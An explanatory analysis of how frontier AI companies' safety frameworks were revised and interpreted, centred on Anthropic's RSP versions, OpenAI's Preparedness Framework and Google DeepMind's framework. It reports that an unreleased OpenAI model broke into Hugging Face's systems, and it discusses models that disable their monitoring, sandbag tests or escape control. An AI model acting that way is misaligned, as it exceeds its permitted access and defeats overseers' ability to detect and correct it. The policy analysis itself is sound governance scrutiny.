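Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel weapons in a way that is hard to classify as tightening or relaxing. The old threshold was met if a model could give capable teams "significant" help in causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one lowers the required damage to effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but it probably raises the required capability, because the model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

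### The commitment to pause and what replaced it

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the wording of version 1.0, in which Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in 2025, allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that they were sufficient.

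This commitment always had an exception. According to GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 broadened the exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

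In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping the ASL-3 protections. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter, and include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. In earlier versions, Anthropic required that level of security of itself. Now the company says it "cannot commit to following" that recommendation alone.

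A Frontier Safety Roadmap partly replaces the old commitment. It lists goals such as unconventional security research, central records of all important AI development work, and internal testers who find more jailbreaks than the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will openly grade its own progress. It also says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious just because it cannot meet it. This resembles a non-regression clause, but it only requires Anthropic to try. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals. One was to launch the security research, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

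An appendix contains three clauses about competitors. They depend on the term "highly capable" model, which means a model past the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and deployment until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
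- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that kind of argument, it must do at least as well as they do, and delay if necessary.
- If a single competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it must make a significant effort to match it. It need not delay anything.

As GovAI points out, Anthropic's starting point has changed from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless to weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals are careful or far behind. This reverses the asymmetry, because the old clause required evidence about competitors before Anthropic could relax its safeguards, whereas the new ones require such evidence before it has to tighten them. When the evidence is unclear, Anthropic can leave its safeguards as they are.

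The evidence may well be unclear, because the second clause requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Suppose there are four, all of them careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. The chance of getting it for all four is 0.8^4, or about 41%, so the clause would not apply more than half the time, even though all four were careful. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information and will have to use its judgement.

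### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself, not the company. He had been pushing for the change for about a year. He does not think today's models pose a high risk of catastrophe, and he had given up on sufficient regulation some time before. His main reason for the change is that the old design had faults. He writes that a voluntary pause was never one of its core goals, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was.

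He thinks the policy worked well at ASL-3. Making Claude resistant to weapons-related jailbreaks required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes it would not have happened without a public goal that leadership supported. He also describes a mild ratchet that nobody had written into the policy. After Anthropic published its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, employees considering a change to the classifiers, or an exemption from them, would point out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. This discouraged, but did not rule out, changes that added risk.

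Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the policy's higher thresholds within two years. The policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves by then, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it without pausing, perhaps for years. He quotes the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which considers the most demanding security standard "currently not possible".

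Everyone involved therefore knew that finding a model had crossed one of these thresholds could greatly damage the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

This is first-hand evidence that people hesitate to invoke a strict trigger when the consequences are severe. ASL-3 security had taken about 5% of Anthropic's staff, and the company applied it to Claude Opus 4 on suspicion. The same people have reason to want much stronger evidence before invoking a trigger that could stop development for years. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and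 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its most capable models, so it did not rely on the finding alone. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

Karnofsky also argues that the early policies assumed a model would cross a visible line, and that the company could then use its findings to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead Anthropic entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish there are more powerful models. Nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that paused on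 evidence like this would probably appear to be raising a false alarm, and that some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

He also defends revising the policy before Anthropic needed the escape clause. Keeping the old text until then would have left staff with two conflicting plans, and he feared that invoking the clause would show other developers that they could scrap such commitments once they became inconvenient.

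### Objections and replies

Most of the critics Mowshowitz quotes did not want Anthropic to keep the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who had earlier disputed Anthropic's compliance with its security standard, called the policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objected that Anthropic had benefited from the promise and should answer for breaking it. He recalls employees describing the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to a mast. He also recalls some adding that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

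A critic had asked under what conditions Anthropic would actually pause, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had answered that the conditions were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had been describing where the lines were, not claiming that Anthropic would never move them. That distinction is consistent with the policy's text, which always allowed amendments, but it would not have reassured the critic.

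Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, asked when Anthropic had stopped regarding the commitments as firm, and argued that staff had used them to dismiss criticism and to recruit people worried about safety. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, answered that there had been no single moment. He said staff could follow early discussion of a similar policy from January 2025, and many had seen drafts for at least three months. Thomas conceded that the text of version 1.0 and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement. By his account, employees could follow discussion of the change more than a year before outsiders heard of it. During that year Anthropic published version 2.1, which stated the commitment in its opening sentence.

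Mowshowitz also objects that nobody could compel Anthropic to keep its word, so the only penalty for breaking it was people's anger. Karnofsky complains that outsiders treated the old policy as a "sacred cow", and Mowshowitz replies that this reaction gave the policy its force. Karnofsky also argues that lawmakers find it easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz sees that as a reason for companies to commit themselves to more.

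Under the old policy, development could halt when a model reached a threshold. Chris Painter of METR worried that without such a rule, danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI viewed the rewrite negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that it would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that nobody will follow. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Their main criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much. For example, it could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or to Board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Anthropic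 sets its own goals and mostly assesses its own work.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to doubt the new reports, because the August report contained a lot of information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose. This supports Karnofsky's claim that the new policy would produce more candour, but it does not answer the objection that a company can be candid about a danger and continue anyway.

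### Who can change the policy

Anthropic removed its commitment to pause by amending the policy rather than using the escape clause, so it did not have to meet any of the clause's conditions.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 critique, shows that version 2.0 had the same rule. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog. It does not have to give notice or invite comments, and the Trust cannot veto changes. The same rule applies to a spelling correction, a new threshold and the removal of the pause. After version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic amended the policy four more times in 134 days.

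Karnofsky argues that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy for any reason. This is a sensible objection to a rule that blocks all loosening of safeguards. However, the amendment rule relies only on the directors' judgement to separate good reasons from bad ones. Requiring the Trust's approval only for changes that weaken a commitment would leave other changes as easy as they are now.

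Anthropic has already adopted an asymmetric rule for one kind of decision. The Board and the Trust normally receive a Risk Report only after it has been approved, but they must approve it themselves if the decision to go ahead rests largely on marginal risk analysis, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. In that case, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its rivals' and describe what the company has done to warn about the danger.

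This puts the extra check where the temptation is greatest, since any developer can argue that "others are doing it anyway". It has two weaknesses. First, the check applies only if Anthropic has concluded that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry. If its officials judge that the risk is low, they can approve the report themselves, which gives them a reason to reach that judgement. Second, the Board could remove the Trust's veto through an ordinary amendment to the policy, after consulting the Trust but without its consent.

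### The automated-research threshold in use

The threshold for automated AI research was the first to test the new policy. It concerns the point at which AI systems speed up their own development so much that other dangers could follow very quickly. Anthropic introduced the threshold in version 2.0 and has rewritten it four times.

Version 2.1 split the threshold for AI research capability in two. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, defined as the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the pace of improvement, which is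 harder to double because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for models to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, with automation plausibly accounting for a substantial part of it and the trend seeming likely to accelerate further. A doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

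Anthropic must compare the new rate of progress both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Suppose that models used to improve by 10 points a year, and that the rate would now have fallen to 5 without AI tools but is still 10 with them. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but the threshold is not met until the rate reaches 20. Anthropic uses both comparisons because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady rate is no sign of that. This is reasonable, but it means that AI could be doing much of the development work without meeting the threshold.

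Outside reviewers examined the threshold before the policy required them to. METR reviewed Anthropic's February report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and objected that the report's argument overlooked a substantial acceleration that might come before full automation. METR also doubted the value of the kind of survey Anthropic had used as evidence, because its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

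Six months later, the dispute was over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its public August report, Anthropic said the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

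In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that METR believed the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

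Version 2.2 placed the burden of proof on Anthropic, so doubtful cases led to tightening. An estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and with an admission that the true value might be higher than the threshold, it would have been very hard to defend as far enough below. Under version 3.4, the threshold counts as met when Anthropic determines that it is, so doubtful cases lead to no change.

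Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. Much of it was open to more than one interpretation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) at METR separately reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The policy's terms for a compulsory review are better because reviewers may publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information.

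Anthropic then declared in the prospectus for its stock market listing, a document meant for investors, that it had met the threshold. Zinner traces the wording through three versions. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Two days later Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

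The declaration gives some support to Karnofsky's view that companies will be more honest when honesty does them less harm. Anthropic made it without waiting for proof, and under the old policy the same finding could have halted its work. But Anthropic made it in a prospectus, where misleading investors has legal consequences, and only after METR had questioned its August figures. The public and private versions of the August report also differed, even though the consequences for development were already mild under the new policy.

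Anthropic's plans for this threshold are the ones GovAI had identified with the Roadmap. The company will complete its ambitious security research and keep central logs of AI development, which other AI systems will search for signs of trouble. It will also assess its models' behaviour systematically, improve its internal search for jailbreaks, and publish its findings subject to outside review. It set itself most of these tasks in February and had started the security research by April. In the filing, it said only that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and would report further.

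It is less certain whether the competitor clauses now apply. They concern a highly capable model that exists or is imminent. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Even if its next model meets the threshold, Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that all competitors have contained the risk. According to Karnofsky, declaring a model past the equivalent threshold in the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. Anthropic did delay some training and releases later that November, but its plans for the threshold did not require it to.

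## How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was revised and interpreted

OpenAI has revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, much less often than Anthropic has revised its own. It published a beta version in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. In August 2026 it announced another rewrite, which it does not appear to have published yet. Because the text has rarely changed, OpenAI's interpretation of it has mattered a lot. In 2025 the company applied a stricter level to one model as a precaution, and in February 2026 it interpreted unclear wording in a way that required fewer safeguards.

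### The 2023 and 2025 versions compared

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), each risk category had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI scored a model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. It could deploy the model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI removed the lower two, saying it had not used them in its day-to-day work.

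| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for deployment | Score with safeguards is medium or lower | Safeguards on a High model "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Score with safeguards is high or lower | Safeguards on a Critical model during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
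| When OpenAI tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before each covered deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the scores | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and testers are available |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly | No longer a priority |
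| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may lower its requirements |

Both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough. In 2023, OpenAI planned to check this by rerunning the same capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. In the 2025 version, OpenAI calls this approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. The change makes sense, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test made up of them, even if a determined attacker could get round the refusals.

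The old rule set a fixed maximum score, while the new one says only "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented this as a stronger requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work.

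OpenAI now tracks a category of danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. To count as severe, a danger must threaten to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Requiring that a danger be measurable works against precaution, because OpenAI does not have to track a danger it cannot yet test for.

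Persuasion did not meet these criteria, although the first worked example in the 2023 version was a model with "high" persuasive ability. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as investigating influence operations and banning the use of its products for political campaigning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to the old definition of critical persuasion, the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for a model that writes good propaganda, but a model at that critical level could plausibly do damage on the scale the framework covers.

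OpenAI also split up model autonomy. It still tracks self-improvement, but it moved long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction) and the ability to survive and replicate independently into a new group called Research Categories, which it studies without setting thresholds. It moved nuclear and radiological threats there too, and added two categories for deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards.

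The thresholds moved in both directions:

- In cybersecurity, one way to reach Critical had been to find and exploit unknown flaws across "all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model reaches the threshold sooner.
- In biology, a model that helped an expert develop any new threat used to count as high. Now it counts only if the threat is highly dangerous, in which case the model is Critical.
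- In AI research, a model used to be critical if it could do research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to halve the computing power needed. Now it must be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for several months.

The 2025 version added safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and requires them for some uses inside OpenAI. The 2023 version had little about misalignment beyond a call for evidence that a critical model would not start critically dangerous tasks on its own.

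### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said that it "will evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewriting was already under way. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had been unable to rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model, Astra.

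As of early December, OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers the company's safeguards from research to deployment, but OpenAI did not present it as a revision of the framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, is a separate document on how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the EU. When announcing it, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

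So there is no new text to compare with the old one. The practices OpenAI announced in August were all stricter than before. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It also requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and its tightest security for work on Astra. But OpenAI could drop these practices without amending the framework, because they are not in it. Someone may also later want to cut the monitoring to save computing power, since OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much as the monitored models do.

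In the rewrite, OpenAI will have to settle what it must do when a model is Critical. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. That version contains no such standard, and OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had not done so when it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. OpenAI released the model two days later.

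OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on the model inside the company, including encryption of its saved versions, monitoring of all its tool use, and alignment tests that can block its internal use. These descriptions may be the specification that the framework demanded, since the framework does not say where OpenAI has to publish one. If so, OpenAI was setting the standard when it already had a model that needed to meet it. Writing the standard into the framework would tighten the rules for Critical models, which so far have no detailed requirements, but it would also replace a halt with a list of conditions that OpenAI can satisfy.

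### Who decides, and whether caution is easier

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reviews the test results and safeguards for each release that the framework covers and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee, whom the framework calls OpenAI Leadership, makes the decision. Leadership can reject the group's recommendation or decide without the group. It also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. The Board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

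Leadership can release a model against the group's advice by the same procedure it would use to hold back a model the group had cleared. Neither decision needs the Board's approval or any new evidence. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, but not the group's recommendation, so outsiders might never learn that Leadership had overridden it. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation.

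A few of the steps before the decision favour caution. The group has a fast track for urgent reports, but only for dangers that are growing quickly. If a model reaches the warning level on the automated tests, the group can declare that it has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research. The framework lets the group clear a model without further research only when the model stays below that level. A significant change to how OpenAI deploys an existing model also requires a new review if it makes the earlier report on safeguards out of date. Removing an important safeguard would presumably count as such a change, so this requirement is the closest thing the framework has to a release condition. But the same decision-makers would decide the outcome of the new review.

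The 2023 version gave the Board more information than the 2025 version does. It required OpenAI's Preparedness team to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, Leadership and the Board, and it required Leadership to consult the Board when appointing the group's members. The 2025 version drops both rules and does not mention the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. Disbanding it would break no rule in the 2025 version, but under the 2023 version it would have left nobody to perform several of the framework's duties.

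Amendments to the framework follow the same route. The group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and Leadership decides. OpenAI's Board can reverse the decision, but its approval isn't required, whereas Anthropic's Board must approve changes to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's process is the same whether a change tightens or loosens the framework.

### The competitor clause

Suppose that a rival releases a model with High capability in biology and hardly any safeguards. Under a clause that OpenAI added in 2025, it may then lower the safeguards it requires in biology, though not in cybersecurity or self-improvement. It has to take several steps:

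1. It must "rigorously confirm" that the rival's model has reached High or Critical and lacks safeguards comparable to its own. A forecast is not enough. Anthropic's clause of 2024 was looser on this point, since it could apply when a rival was merely about to pass a threshold.
2. It must assess that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
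4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI carries out the first two steps itself, and nobody outside the company has to agree with the result. The clause sets no deadline for the public acknowledgement, so it could come after the change. The fourth condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, even if the rival improves them, but if the rival has almost none, OpenAI needs only slightly more. If the rival withdraws its model, the clause doesn't require OpenAI to return to its earlier level of safeguards.

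OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. The GovAI brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions no case of it, and OpenAI could not have used it properly since then without saying so publicly.

The framework also lets rivals affect OpenAI's safeguards in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. None of the clause's conditions apply to that judgement. If the group accepted weaker safeguards because a rival's model was already available, OpenAI could call them sufficient and would have nothing to acknowledge, because it would not have lowered a requirement.

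### The debate over judging risk relative to rivals

OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a careless rival limits how much good OpenAI's safeguards can do. If anyone can get help with a weapon from another company's model, refusing the same help protects few people. Williams and colleagues call this argument intuitively reasonable. They add a motive not stated in any of the frameworks, which is that a careless rival saves the time and money that safeguards require.

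The earlier calculation of when a safeguard is worth its cost can include this argument. Let s be the share of the harm that would happen anyway because the rival would give the same help to people OpenAI turned away. The safeguard then prevents only (1 − s) × p × H. Suppose it costs $1 million a month, the chance that the model is dangerous is 1%, and the harm would be $1 billion. With no rival, the safeguard prevents an expected $10 million of harm. If s is above 90%, it prevents less than $1 million and is no longer worth its cost.

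But the framework covers much larger harms. If H is $100 billion, the safeguard is worth its cost until s reaches 99.9%. The argument for matching a rival is therefore weakest for the disasters the clause covers, because nearly every attacker would have to be able to switch for the safeguard not to be worth its cost.

Williams and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would. Attackers may not know that the rival's model can help them, or may find it hard to use, particularly if they have to run it on their own computers. They may also do better with two unguarded models than with one, since the models may have different strengths. In that case, lowering the second company's safeguards adds a danger that the first company's model did not create.

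Switching matters even less when the danger comes from the model itself. If one badly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second one roughly doubles the risk, and the two might also interact. The brief makes a similar point about accidents such as harmful health advice, which increase with the number of users. This second point is a good objection to comparing risks with rivals in general, but it barely applies to OpenAI's clause, because the clause covers only the three tracked categories.

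A company would also have trouble establishing the facts. Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and OpenAI would have to reach a firm conclusion about a model it did not build. Rivals keep some of their safeguards secret, and safeguards applied during training may not be visible from outside. A company that wants to cut its costs will tend to overestimate what the rival's model can do and underestimate how well the rival protects it, and both errors favour relaxation. Williams and colleagues found no framework that explains how a company would make these comparisons.

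Even with accurate comparisons, a single company that relaxes its safeguards could lower standards across the industry when every company may follow the least careful one. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this decline but does not prevent it. Small increases in risk can also compound. If each company considers a 5% increase in total risk too small to be meaningful, ten such decisions in a row would raise the risk by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), although each one met the condition.

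The brief compares this with aviation, where it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. But airlines have a regulator that can deal with the competitor. An AI company that keeps expensive safeguards while a rival ignores the danger does not, which is the strongest argument for the clause. OpenAI later proposed another answer to this problem in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), which called for collective action among the leading developers, together with government measures, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities.

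### ChatGPT Agent: a doubt that led to more safeguards

In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, as having High capability in biology. It did so as a precaution, before establishing that the model met the threshold. The model therefore needed High-standard security and protections against misuse before release.

Anthropic's policy had required it to take the same kind of precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May of that year. OpenAI's framework only commits it to "start to work on safeguards" when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group judges from all the evidence whether the model has crossed it. OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. The framework therefore allowed the precaution with ChatGPT Agent but did not require it.

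In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra on the basis of preliminary tests, following its 2025 approach to biology, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Further tests confirmed that the model was Critical, so the early precaution proved correct in that case.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: a doubt that led to fewer

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI deploys a model at that level internally on a large scale, the 2025 framework requires safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment", which an appendix describes. No other tracked category has this requirement. The worry is that a model skilled at hacking could disable the controls OpenAI uses to monitor it and so prevent the company from noticing other dangers.

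Gallagher describes the dispute in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. In the introduction to its safety report on the model, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, however, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy. It added that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability.

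The Midas Project lists the case under the heading "Evading the rules". Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the language was not ambiguous.

The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. A column beside the required safeguards explains the risk and describes the danger to OpenAI's own controls as arising "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". A model that cannot act for long without direction is much less likely to disable its monitoring. But the condition appears only in that explanation. The requirement itself applies to any High model that OpenAI deploys internally on a large scale.

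The appendix named in the requirement supports the critics more strongly. It lists several claims OpenAI could make to show that a misaligned model would not do severe harm, including that the model cannot act autonomously. The suggested evidence for that claim is tests showing that the model lacks long-range autonomy. So the framework does take autonomy into account, but OpenAI has to show that the model lacks it. Although the appendix gives these only as examples, a company with no robust test for autonomy could not make the claim about autonomy and would need another, such as that it effectively monitors what the model does.

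The two readings therefore differ when OpenAI does not know whether the model has autonomy. The critics would apply the safeguards until OpenAI shows that it does not, while OpenAI would apply them only once someone shows that it does. OpenAI had resolved the same kind of doubt about ChatGPT Agent by choosing more protection.

The narrow reading also has consequences beyond one model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. If that trigger also depends on an ability that OpenAI cannot measure well, a High model may never set it off. Gallagher notes that there is no independent body to settle such a dispute before a model ships. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model, and Leadership makes all other final decisions.

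OpenAI could have ended the argument by amending the text to support either reading, but it appears to have left the wording unchanged. Seven months later, it wrote in Astra's system card that the framework required safeguards for internal use "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This explanation includes both conditions from OpenAI's February reading. Astra met both, and as a Critical model it would have needed safeguards during development anyway.

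## Changed and narrowly read commitments at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, released a model that exceeded a numerical limit in the company's own framework. In February 2026 critics accused Google of reading its framework too narrowly when it updated its Gemini models. OpenAI faced a similar complaint at the time over GPT-5.3-Codex. In April 2026 Meta published a new framework, which outside reviewers think weakened a promise to stop development. Google, xAI and Meta could all make these decisions without anyone else's consent.

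### Four versions of Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It runs "early warning" tests that should alert it before a model reaches one. The company has published four versions of its framework since May 2024.

| Version | If a model sets off an alert before safeguards are ready | When the company tests again |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | It "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests | It aims for every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning |
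| 2.0, February 2025 | Its response plan "may involve" a hold | Regularly, and when a model may be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones |
| 3.0, September 2025 | No mention of a hold, but release requires an accepted safety case | After "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0 | After such a gain, if the company also believes it could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable |

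In the *Frontier Safety Framework*, as first published, Google DeepMind promised a pause but allowed itself to continue without one if extra protocols ensured that models had adequate security before reaching a threshold and adequate protection against misuse before going into use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) made a pause one of several possible responses, and since version 3.0 the framework has not mentioned one.

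Google DeepMind still restricts deployment, but in a different form. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company can release a model that has crossed a threshold only after an internal body accepts a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is low enough. The restrictions on further development are much weaker. The company can continue developing the model without protections against misuse. It must have adequate security for the weights, but it may decide that its existing security is adequate. Version 3.1 made the conditions for accepting a risk somewhat firmer by deleting the words "for example", which had introduced them in version 3.0.

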